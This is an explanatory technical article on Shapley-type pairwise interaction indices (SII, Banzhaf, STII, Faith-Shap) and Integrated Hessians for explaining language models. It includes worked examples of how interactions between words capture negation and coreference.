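# Pairwise interaction explanations for neural language models, and what they show about negation and coreference

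## What is an interaction between two words, and why do single-word scores miss it?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. In a neural language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words or classify sentences), the parts are usually words or tokens, which are the words and word fragments that the model splits its input into. Interaction explanations also score pairs of words. A pair's score measures how much the presence of one word changes the effect of the other. Negation, as in "not bad", and coreference, as in the link between "she" and the person it refers to, are natural cases for such explanations because their meaning depends on combinations of words.

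### Keeping some words and removing the rest

Many attribution methods remove part of the input and see how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing methods that work this way. They differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. The paper traces this approach to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one circumstance.

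The terms come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how players who cooperate should divide their winnings. A *feature* is a unit of input that can be kept or removed, and it corresponds to a player. A *coalition* is the set of features kept in the input. The *value function*, v(S), is the model output under study when only the features in coalition S remain. A ten-word sentence has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions, and v assigns a number to each.

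Cutting a word out of a sentence would shift its neighbours into new positions, so the word is usually masked instead, meaning that a stand-in called the *baseline* takes its place. The word's score is always relative to the way it was left out. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, describe the common baselines: a padding token, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent the word, or a word drawn at random from some distribution. They also warn that with a fixed baseline the model may behave erratically, because the input is unlike anything in its training data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function, which defines the model's output when some words are left out, often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of attribution.

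### The Shapley value

Given v, how much credit does each word get? One could keep a word on its own and record the output, or take it out of the full sentence and record the drop. The two answers can differ wildly, as the example below shows. The *Shapley value* averages over these situations and everything in between. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average that change over all orders. For n features in a set N:

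$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to a coalition S that does not include i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. His paper, which Cambridge University Press put online as *A value for n-person games* (2009), shows that it is the only solution that satisfies three axioms. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The values of all features add up to the output for the full input minus the output when every feature is absent. SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies Shapley values to machine-learning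 models. On text it gives one number per token, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes the familiar display of these numbers as a heat map over the sentence.

### "Not bad", worked through

Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the two-word review "not bad". It outputs the log-odds of positive sentiment, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". Zero means the two are equally likely. The numbers in this example are invented.

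| Words kept | v, in log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| "not" | −0.5 | 38% |
| "bad" | −2 | 12% |
| "not" and "bad" | +1.5 | 82% |

If the two words simply added their effects, the full review would score −2.5. It scores +1.5. The difference is the pairwise interaction:

v(not, bad) − v(not) − v(bad) + v(none) = 1.5 + 0.5 + 2 + 0 = **+4**

Each word's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output over the two possible orders. When "not" comes first, it changes the output by −0.5. When it comes second, after "bad", it raises the output from −2 to +1.5, a change of +3.5, so its Shapley value is +1.5. When "bad" comes first, it changes the output by −2. When it comes second, it raises the output from −0.5 to +1.5, a change of +2, so its Shapley value is 0.

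So a heat map would show "not" as the whole reason for the positive verdict and leave "bad" blank. Yet "bad" has a strong effect in both orders, lowering the score when added first and raising it when added after "not", and averaging cancels these effects. With two features and v(none) = 0, each Shapley value equals the word's effect on its own plus half the interaction: −0.5 + 2 for "not", −2 + 2 for "bad". The value for "bad" is exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen here, but the mixing happens whatever the numbers are. Jumelet and Zuidema object to this mixing when they write that attribution lumps interactions together with the effects of single features.

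A second, cruder classifier scores "not" as +1.5 in every context and "bad" as 0. Its Shapley values on this review are also +1.5 and 0, even though it ignores "bad" and the first classifier reverses the word's meaning. But the interaction between the two words is +4 in the first classifier and 0 in the second.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) makes the same point with a network that computes "exclusive or", meaning its output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. The paper first applies Integrated Gradients, a single-feature method that follows the model's slope from a baseline to the input. This method gave identical scores to the input with both features off and the input with both on, although nothing happened in the first case and two positive effects cancelled in the second. The pairwise scores for the two inputs were different.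 If the outputs are rounded to 1 or 0, the interaction when both features are on is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

This does not make the Shapley value a wrong way to share credit. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a study in which 34 people saw a toy model where a patient's risk score rises from 20 to 80 when fever and cough occur together. When they were asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, the most popular answer was an equal split, which is also the Shapley answer. People seem content to halve a joint effect when assigning credit, but someone who wants to know how the model treats "bad" after "not" needs the joint effect itself.

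### What the sign means

A pair has a positive interaction when it raises the output more than its parts do, and a negative interaction when it raises the output less. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) interpret this to mean that players have an interest in cooperating when their interaction is positive and had better not join together when it is negative. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, call positive interactions complementary and negative ones redundant.

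These glosses suit games in which every player adds value. They fit sentiment less well, because words can also lower the output. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each score −2 alone and −2.5 together. The second word adds little to the first, so the two are redundant in the ordinary sense, yet their interaction is positive (−2.5 + 2 + 2 = +1.5). The same thing happens in real models. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) examined a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict house prices, and found that most influential pairs of features acted as substitutes. Where the predicted price was below average, the single effects were negative and the pair effects positive.

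The interaction score for negation has no fixed sign either. If "good" scores +2 alone and "not good" scores −1.5, with "not" still at −0.5, the interaction is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −3. The sign alone therefore can't show whether one word negates the other; you also need each word's separate effect. If the output is the log-odds of *negative* sentiment, every sign flips.

The interaction also depends on the scale of the output. If a model adds +2 to the log-odds for each of two words and does nothing else, the interaction is zero in log-odds. In probabilities, the four outputs are 50%, 88%, 88% and 98%, and the same subtraction gives about −0.28, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

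### Interaction is not correlation

Two words interact when a model's response to one depends on the other. They are correlated when they appear together in texts more often than they would by chance. "Monty" and "Python" are strongly correlated in English, but they don't interact in a model that gives each word a fixed score and adds the scores. Conversely, the two inputs to an "exclusive or" can be statistically independent in the data and still interact as strongly as two features can.

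Correlation and interaction are connected in practice in two ways. First, correlated data can lead a model to treat features as interchangeable, which is how Dhamdhere and his co-authors explain the substitutes in their house-price model. The interaction there is real, and correlation probably caused it. Second, some value functions fill in absent features with values that are likely given the ones that remain. Keeping "Monty" alone is then nearly the same as keeping both words, since the method will fill in "Python". If "Monty" and "Python" each add +1 in a purely additive model, v(Monty), v(Python) and v(both) are all about 2, and with v(none) at 0 the interaction is about −2. That interaction comes entirely from the data, and it would be zero if absent words were replaced with a fixed mask. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of value function agree only when the features are independent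 of one another, which words in a sentence never are.

Readers may also mistake attention weights for interactions. These weights set how much information passes from one token to another in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. But information can pass between two tokens without making the effect of one on the output depend on the other. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports only weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and Shapley interaction values in a preliminary look at selected sentences.

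### Why negation and coreference are good tests

*Negation* denies or reverses something, usually through a word such as "not", "no" or "never", as in "The soup was not hot." Its *scope* is the part of the sentence that the denial covers. In "The plot was not clever but the acting was good", the scope includes "clever" but not "good".

*Coreference* holds between expressions that refer to the same person or thing, like "Maria" and "she" in "Maria sat down because she was tired." In *anaphora*, an expression depends on an earlier one for its interpretation. The two often coincide, but in "Tom bought a red bicycle and Eva bought a blue one", the word "one" gets its meaning from "bicycle" without referring to the same bicycle. The *antecedent* is the earlier expression that a pronoun or other anaphor refers back to, such as "the dog" in "The dog saw the cat before it barked."

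A model that only adds up word effects cannot handle negation in general. In such a model, the log-odds of positive sentiment equal a constant c plus a number for each word present: g for "good", b for "bad", and n for "not".

- "Good" should come out positive and "bad" negative, so c + g > 0 > c + b, and g must be larger than b.
- "Not good" should come out negative and "not bad" positive, so c + n + g < 0 < c + n + b, and g must be smaller than b.

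No numbers satisfy both lines, so any model that gets all four phrases right must contain an interaction. Dhamdhere and his co-authors conclude that negation should show up as an interaction between the negating word and the sentiment word it modifies, and that a network without a detectable one needs fixing. But the argument needs all four phrases. The crude classifier above, with +1.5 for "not" and nothing for "bad", gets "not bad" right by addition alone, so a correct answer on one sentence is little evidence of an interaction.

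Coreference has the same structure. For the sentence "Anna called Paul because she was late", a model could output the log-odds that the *first-named* person was late. The answer is yes with "she" and no with "he", and swapping the names reverses both answers. No additive scores for name order and pronoun can produce all four answers, because they lead to the contradiction above. This result depends on the choice of output. If the output is instead the log-odds of the answer "Anna" over the answer "Paul", "she" can determine the answer on its own, so an additive model works.

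### From game theory to machine learning

The measure is much older than language models. *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) extended v from whole coalitions to a smooth function in which a player can be partly present, mainly to help compute the values of large games. Fujimoto and colleagues credit the same paper with what was probably the first index of interaction between two players, a weighted average of the four-term difference over all coalitions of the others. The index seems to have gone largely unnoticed. Toshiaki Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it some twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch extended it to groups of more than two players. When Grabisch and Roubens gave the subject an axiomatic foundation in 1999, they wrote that, as far as they knew, cooperative game theory had never considered interaction. The early applications were in multicriteria decision making,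 where an analyst wants to know whether two criteria overlap or reinforce each other.

Lundberg and colleagues introduced the index to machine learning in 2018 as "SHAP interaction values" for models built from decision trees. Two years later, Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed a variant whose scores add up to the model's output relative to the baseline, and tried it on a sentiment classifier and a question-answering network. The title of *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) suggests that computing such scores is still a research problem.

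## How do the Shapley-type interaction indices differ?

In the two-word review "not bad", the interaction has only one possible value, because there are no other words to keep or remove. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through a two-feature game of this kind and finds that the popular Shapley-type indices all return the same number. In longer inputs, the way two words interact may depend on whether a third is present, so each pair can have several measurements. An *interaction index* is a rule for combining them into a single score.

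The four indices relevant here are the Shapley interaction index (SII), the Banzhaf interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII) and Faith-Shap. They can assign different strengths, and sometimes different signs, to the same interaction.

### One measurement, four sets of weights

Let S be the *context*, meaning the other words that stay in the input while the pair comes and goes, and write v(S, i) for the output when word i is kept along with S. The interaction between words i and j in that context is the *second difference*:

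$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S, i, j) - v(S, i) - v(S, j) + v(S)$$

This is the four-term difference from the "not bad" example with S added to every term. In a ten-word sentence, the eight words outside the pair form 2⁸ = 256 contexts, so every pair has 256 second differences.

All four pair scores are weighted averages of these second differences. For n words, with each sum running over every context S that leaves out i and j:

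$$\text{SII}_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

$$\text{Banzhaf}_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

$$\text{STII}_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{2}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

$$\text{Faith-Shap}_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{6\,(|S|+1)!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

The STII and Faith-Shap formulas are for an explanation of *order* 2, which scores single words and pairs but nothing larger. Both indices give a pair a different score if the analyst also scores triples. SII and Banzhaf scores don't depend on the explanation's order.

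The weights differ more than they appear to. The next table shows, for a pair of words in a ten-word sentence, the share of the total weight that falls on contexts of each of three sizes.

| Index | No other word kept | Four of the eight kept | All eight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Banzhaf | 0.4% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| STII | 20.0% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Faith-Shap | 5.5% | 15.2% | 5.5% |

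SII gives each context size the same total weight. Banzhaf gives each individual context the same weight, so most of its weight goes to contexts with about half of the other words, since these are the most numerous. In a ten-word sentence, STII gives the pair alone nine times the weight of the pair in the full sentence.

Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the difference between SII and STII with random orderings. SII treats the two words as a single unit, shuffles it with the other words, and measures the second difference in the context of the words that come before it. STII shuffles all the words separately and uses as context only those that come before both members of the pair. A word is less likely to come before both members than before a single unit, so STII's contexts are smaller on average.

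The indices can also be compared using Owen's extension of v, which Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, describe as the expected output when each feature is present independently with a given probability. Suppose each word outside the pair is present with probability x. SII averages the pair's expected second difference evenly over x from 0 to 1, while Banzhaf evaluates it at x = ½. STII weights it by 2(1 − x), which favours contexts with few words present, and Faith-Shap weights it by 6x(1 − x), which favours contexts with about half the words present.

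This choice matters in practice for text because STII relies the most on inputs with nearly every word masked, which are about as far from ordinary language as possible.

### The axioms behind the weights

Nobody chose these weights directly. They follow from *axioms*, which are conditions that an index should satisfy. All four indices share three of them:

- **Linearity:** if v is the sum of two value functions, its scores are the sums of theirs.
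- **Symmetry:** words that affect the output identically get identical scores.
- **Dummy:** a word that never changes the output has no interaction with any other word.

A fourth axiom, *efficiency*, requires all the scores to add up to v(all words) − v(none). Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms for single-word scores. Many possible indices satisfy them for pairs, so each index needs a further condition to define it uniquely, and some indices drop efficiency to meet that condition.

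Grabisch and Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index (SII) using a recursive axiom in place of efficiency. For a pair of features i and j, this axiom defines the interaction as the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. The Banzhaf interaction index follows the same recursion but starts from the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contribution with equal weight on every coalition.

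The Banzhaf index also satisfies the *generalised 2-efficiency* axiom. If two features merge into one, the merged feature's interaction with a third equals the sum of their separate interactions with it. This is unusually relevant to language models because a tokeniser may split a rare word into two fragments. The analyst can then add the fragments' scores to get the score for the whole word.

STII keeps efficiency and adds the *interaction distribution* axiom. This axiom concerns "pure" interactions, where the output is zero unless every word in some set is present. For these interactions, any group smaller than both that set and the order of the explanation must score zero.

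Faith-Shap also keeps efficiency, but its extra condition is about accuracy. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, ask for the scores E that best reproduce the model's output on every coalition when one adds up the scores of the words and pairs in it. Formally, the scores minimise

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le 2} E_T\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

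Here S is any coalition, including those that contain the pair. The weight μ is infinite for the empty and the full input, which forces an exact match there and so guarantees efficiency. With single-word scores only, the solution to the same problem is the Shapley value, which is why Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Shap its natural generalisation. They consider the recursive and interaction distribution axioms less natural. However, STII satisfies the same four standard axioms as Faith-Shap. The requirement of a best fit singles out Faith-Shap, and it is also an extra condition, though an attractive one.

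### Möbius coefficients

The indices become easier to compare once v is broken into pieces that belong to exactly one set of words each. These pieces are the *Möbius coefficients*, which *SPEX* (2025) also calls Harsanyi dividends. For a set T,

$$a(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

The coefficient for a single word is its effect on its own, v(i) − v(none). For a pair, it is the second difference with no other word kept. For a triple, it is the part of the joint output that the three words and their three pairs do not account for. The coefficients of all subsets of S add up to exactly v(S), but a ten-word sentence has 1,024 coefficients, more than most people would want to read.

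The second difference Δ_ij is also a sum of Möbius coefficients. With a third word k in the context, Δ_ij({k}) = a(ij) + a(ijk). Larger contexts add more higher-order coefficients. Each pair score is therefore the pair's own coefficient plus a share of every larger effect that involves both words, and the indices differ in the size of that share. This table gives each pair's share of an effect among t words.

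| Index (order 2 where it matters) | General share | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/(t − 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(t−2) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| STII | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| Faith-Shap | 6/(t(t + 1)) | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/5 |

If a model has no effects involving more than two words, all four indices return a(ij), because there are no larger effects to divide among pairs. *Learning to Understand* (2024) states this for Faith-Shap, and Dhamdhere and his co-authors note that SII and STII coincide in that case. So if the indices disagree on a pair when their scores are exact rather than estimated, that is a sign of higher-order interaction.

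Some recent papers get these formulas wrong. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) correctly states that every pairwise index in the literature is a linear combination of Möbius coefficients, but wrongly claims that STII and Faith-Shap use only the pair's own coefficient at the pair level. Under the original definitions, both indices also include a share of every larger effect at order 2. *TT-FSI* (2026) prints a formula for STII with SII's weights.

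### "Never fails to impress", worked through

This example uses a review that says a film "never fails to impress", with "never", "fails" and "impress" as the three features. As before, the output is the log-odds of positive sentiment and the numbers are invented.

| Words kept | v | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −2 |
| impress | 2 | 2 |
| never, fails | 0 | 3 |
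| never, impress | −2 | −3 |
| fails, impress | −2 | −2 |
| never, fails, impress | 2 | 5 |

The classifier labels "never impress" and "fails impress" negative and the full phrase positive, as a competent reader would. The coefficient for "never" and "fails" is 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The coefficient for the triple is 2 minus the sum of the six coefficients for single words and pairs, or 2 − (−3) = 5. This is the largest coefficient in the table because the positive label depends on all three words.

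Each pair has two contexts, one without the third word and one with it. The second difference for "never" and "fails" is 3 when "impress" is missing and 3 + 5 = 8 when it is present. For "never" and "impress" it is −3 without the third word and 2 with it, and for "fails" and "impress" it is −2 and 3. SII, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap weight the two contexts equally. STII gives two thirds of the weight to the context without the third word and one third to the context with it.

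| | SII | Banzhaf | Faith-Shap | STII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.67 |
| never, impress | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.33 |
| fails, impress | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| never | 0.67 | 0.25 | −1.83 | −1 |
| fails | 0.17 | −0.25 | −2.83 | −2 |
| impress | 1.17 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Sum before rounding | 7.5 | 6.25 | 2 | 2 |

The single-word scores in the SII column are Shapley values, and those in the Banzhaf column are Banzhaf values. SII, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap agree on the pairs only because there are three words. All three indices give a pair half of a three-word effect, as the table of shares shows, but their pair scores could differ if there were a fourth word.

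"Fails" and "impress" have a positive interaction under three indices and a negative one under STII. Neither sign is wrong, because the interaction is −2 when "never" is absent and 3 when it is present. SII averages these values to 0.5, so a reader who saw only that score might conclude that the model barely connects the two words, although the interaction is substantial in both contexts. All four indices agree that "never" and "fails" interact strongly and positively.

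The bottom row is a check on efficiency. STII and Faith-Shap scores add up to 2, which is v for the full phrase. The Shapley values alone also add up to 2, so including the SII pairs, which add up to 5.5, brings the total to 7.5.

The recursive axiom also holds. The Shapley value of "never" is 3 if "fails" is always present and −2.5 if it is always absent. The difference is the SII score, 5.5, which is positive because "never" helps the review when "fails" is there to be negated and hurts it otherwise. The merging property of the Banzhaf index holds as well. If "never fails" is one feature, its interaction with "impress" is 2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 0, which equals the sum of the two words' separate interactions with "impress", −0.5 + 0.5. The STII lacks this property, since its two corresponding scores add up to −1.67.

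### Splitting the score in half

Lundberg and colleagues found a simple way to make SII add up. Their *SHAP interaction values* form a square table with one row and one column per feature. Each pair's SII score goes half into the cell for (i, j) and half into the cell for (j, i). The diagonal holds the main effects, which are what remains of each Shapley value after subtracting the halves in its row:

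$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}, \qquad \Phi_{ij} = \Phi_{ji} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{SII}_{ij}$$

Each row then adds up to that feature's Shapley value, and the whole table adds up to the model output relative to the baseline. For "not bad", the interaction appears in two cells of +2 each, and the main effects are −0.5 and −2, the effects of the words on their own.

With more than two words, a main effect may no longer equal the word's effect on its own. In "never fails to impress", the 5.5 for "never" and "fails" is split into two cells of 2.75, and the main effects are −1.83, −2.83 and 1.17. None of these main effects equals the word's own effect, because each includes part of the three-word effect. The main effects match the Faith-Shap scores exactly, which always happens with three features but not in general.

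A single cell in a table of SHAP interaction values shows half of the interaction between two words, so a comparison with SII scores from another program may be off by a factor of two. The equal split is only a convention and does not mean that the two words affect each other equally. The table can't show whether "not" modifies "bad" or the reverse. *TT-FSI* describes a related index, k-SII, which restores efficiency by aggregating SII scores of higher orders.

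### How much should adding up count?

Dhamdhere and his co-authors designed STII because they thought SII's missing efficiency did real damage. One of their examples is a model with three on/off features that adds 1 for each feature present and a further amount c when all three are. They expect main effects of 1 and an even division of c among the three pairs, which is what STII returns. SII gives each pair c/2, so the pairs total 1.5c. If one then subtracts halves as in the SHAP table, the main effects come to 1 − c/6 and turn negative when c exceeds 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its own formula.)

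The inflation grows with the number of features that interact. When the output is 1 only if all n features are present, SII gives each pair 1/(n − 1), so the pair scores add up to n/2. With ten features, they add up to 5 even though the output is 1. An analyst who does not know how many features interact cannot correct for this.

Dhamdhere and colleagues' other example is majority voting, where the output is 1 if at least half of the features are present. With three features, the second difference for a pair is +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present. SII averages these to zero for every pair, which they find absurd for a function that depends entirely on features acting together. STII assigns 1/3 to each pair and zero to each single feature.

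This example supports efficiency less than it seems to, because Faith-Shap is efficient and also gives every pair zero on the same three-feature vote. It gives each feature 1/3, as if the votes added up. The zero comes from weighting the two contexts equally, and STII avoids it by giving the smaller one more weight.

### Why STII pushes larger effects into the pairs

For a pure three-word effect of size 1 and an explanation of order 2, the interaction distribution axiom sets the three single-word scores to zero. The dummy axiom sets the score of any pair that includes an outside word to zero. The three remaining pair scores must add up to 1 by efficiency and be equal by symmetry, so each is 1/3. Any value function is a sum of pure effects whose sizes are its Möbius coefficients, so linearity extends the result to all value functions.

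This design keeps the effects of larger groups out of the lower-order scores. In an order-2 explanation, a single-word score reflects only that word's own effect, and the pair scores, which are the top order, include the effects of all larger groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare this to a Taylor series, which approximates a function by its value and slopes at one point and collects the rest in a remainder term. They acknowledge that the top-order scores therefore mix effects of different sizes, and that a higher order reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. For "never fails to impress", an order-3 explanation returns the Möbius coefficients. With the same model and sentence, the score for "never" and "fails" drops from 4.67 to 3, and the one for "fails" and "impress" drops from −0.33 to −2.

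Tsai and his co-authors object to how this index calculates both single-word and pair scores. Each single-word score comes only from inputs in which every other word is missing, so it doesn't reflect the word's effect when other words are present. The pair scores then have to account for the rest of the model's output on the full input. As a result, the scores together can misrepresent the output when only some of the words are missing.

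They illustrate this with a team of eleven people. A person working alone produces nothing. A larger team produces one unit per member, minus a loss p for each pair of members, since any two may fail to cooperate. They argue that a sensible explanation would give each person about 1 and each pair about −p. When p is 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. STII gives each person 0, because a person alone produces nothing, and each pair +0.1, because the 55 pair scores must add up to the whole team's output of 5.5. When p is 0.2, the losses cancel the full team's output, and every STII score is zero even though teams of two to ten people produce something. SII does not do well either, giving each pair 0 when p is 0.1 and −0.1 when p is 0.2.

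The example favors Faith-Shap because the game is irregular only at a team size of one, which is where STII gets its scores for individual players. But text may well have the same irregularity. For example, we learn little about what "was" does in a sentence from a classifier's response to the word alone.

The trade-off is milder for "Never fails to impress". Adding up the scores of a coalition's words and pairs gives a prediction of its v. With STII, this prediction is exact for single words but 1.67 too high for every pair of words. With Faith-Shap, it is off for all six of these coalitions, but only by 0.83 each, and the total squared error is half as large. Both indices are exact for the empty and the full phrase.

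### "Completely blown away": three indices on a real review

Tsai and colleagues also compared the indices on real text. They used BERT, a transformer, trained to predict whether a film review is positive from its first two sentences. Its test accuracy was 82%. One review reads "I still remember watching Satya for the first time. I was completely blown away." The model gave it a 99.4% probability of being positive. The experimenters used this probability, not the log-odds, as the value function, and removed words by deleting them from the text.

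| Rank among pairs | Faith-Shap | STII | SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blown, away: 0.293 | blown, away: 0.345 | blown, away: 0.318 |
| 2 | remember, blown: −0.158 | the, first: 0.191 | was, remember: 0.237 |
| 3 | time, away: −0.127 | time, first: 0.182 | remember, blown: −0.180 |
| 4 | completely, away: −0.101 | watching, for: −0.169 | time, Satya: −0.167 |
| 5 | Satya, time: −0.091 | time, away: −0.167 | the, first: 0.144 |

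All three indices rank "blown" and "away" first, with similar scores. (The paper gives the Faith-Shap score as 0.283 in the main text and 0.293 in the appendix.) This is an easy case, since "blown away" is an idiom whose parts mean little by themselves. The rankings diverge below the top pair. Five pairs appear in all three of the paper's lists of the fifteen highest scores, and each has the same sign in every list.

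The lower ranks are weak evidence of how the indices differ. The review has 14 words and therefore 16,384 coalitions, of which the experimenters sampled 4,000 for Faith-Shap and STII. They estimated Faith-Shap with a regression that pushes small scores towards zero, and STII by averaging over random orderings, so some of the differences may come from the estimators rather than the indices. The SII list also contains the pair "was" and "remember" twice, with scores of 0.237 and −0.074. Each word occurs only once in the review, so at least one of the scores must be wrong.

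Some of the negative scores, such as the one for "remember" and "blown", probably come from the probability scale, since the prediction is already close to 100%.

The Faith-Shap paper's main criticism of the rival indices on this data concerns their scores for single words. Under STII, a word's score is the model's prediction for a review containing only that word minus its prediction for an empty review, which the paper calls trivial. Under SII, single-word scores are Shapley values, which already include the interactions, so they can't be ranked against the scores for pairs. Faith-Shap puts words and pairs on one scale, where "remember", at 0.337, ranks above "blown away". This ranking may surprise a human reader, and the comparison includes no independent check of whether it is right.

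### What each index is suited to

SII suits the question of how one word's presence changes the credit another receives, because the recursive axiom defines interaction as that change. Its scores do not depend on the order of the explanation, and they fit with any Shapley values an analyst already has. Lundberg and colleagues emphasise that the SHAP version separates main effects from interactions in individual predictions, which reveals patterns that single scores hide. Heidari and Rabusseau also use SII for pairs, to explain models of molecules. SII is a poor choice for statements such as "this pair accounts for 30% of the output", because its scores are not shares of any total.

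The Banzhaf index weights all contexts equally, which suits cases where there is no reason to prefer one over another. Its merging property helps when the units of the input are somewhat arbitrary, as tokens are. Tsai and colleagues show that its pair scores equal those of their Faith-Banzhaf index, which is the best order-2 fit when every coalition counts equally. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* uses Faith-Banzhaf to explain CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. In a long sentence, though, the Banzhaf index puts nearly all its weight on inputs with about half of the words missing.

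STII divides the model's output among single words and pairs, counting every part of it once. Its proponents stress that an order-2 explanation is complete with one score per word and one per pair, whereas a full account using SII would require comparing scores for all 2ⁿ sets of features. STII's single-word scores are also simple to interpret, and the method works best when the model's behaviour on short fragments matters in itself.

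Faith-Shap suits an analyst who wants a compact approximation of the model that predicts its output when various words are missing. The Faith-Shap paper argues that an explanation should above all match the model's output on every coalition of words, not only on the full input. It also reports that Faith-Shap scores took fewer model evaluations to estimate than STII or SII in its tests, because they solve a regression problem.

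## What other methods measure how one word changes another's effect?

The Shapley-type indices remove words, measure the second difference and average it over contexts. Other methods change part of that procedure. Integrated Hessians uses derivatives instead of removing words. Archipelago measures the second difference in only two contexts, then scores groups of words by a different rule. HEDGE and Integrated Directional Gradients work with phrases. Several newer methods are designed to give interactions a direction, so that the effect of "not" on "bad" can differ from the effect of "bad" on "not".

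### Integrated Hessians

The second derivative of a function f with respect to two inputs measures how quickly the slope along one input changes as the other increases. It is the second difference for very small steps. The table of all second derivatives is called the *Hessian*. Janizek and colleagues show that computing second derivatives only at the input can miss interactions. The output of their "exclusive or" network is flat around all four inputs, so every second derivative there is zero, even though the two features interact strongly. Their method, *Integrated Hessians*, adds up second derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input.

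It builds on Integrated Gradients, which does the same with first derivatives. If x is the input and x′ the baseline, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it again and ask how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features, the result is a double integral of f_ij, the second derivative of f with respect to features i and j:

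$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,f_{ij}\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The entry for a feature with itself, Γ_ii, has the same form plus a term that integrates the first derivative. The matrix is symmetric. Row i adds up to φ_i, and all the entries add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a sum over points on the path approximates the integrals. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points, often about 50, were enough to make the totals approximately right.

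Suppose f = x₁·x₂ and the baseline is zero. Neither feature has any effect without the other, so the whole product is interaction. The mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are each a quarter of the product. The first derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the extra term in Γ₁₁ is also a quarter of the product, and the same holds for Γ₂₂.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
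|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ¼ x₁x₂ | ¼ x₁x₂ |
| x₂ | ¼ x₁x₂ | ¼ x₁x₂ |

Half of a pure interaction therefore appears on the diagonal, where a reader would mistake it for main effects. The SHAP interaction values for the same function are ½ in each off-diagonal cell and zero on the diagonal. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ_ii as the main effect that remains after subtracting all interactions, but they guarantee this only for a feature that does not interact with any other.

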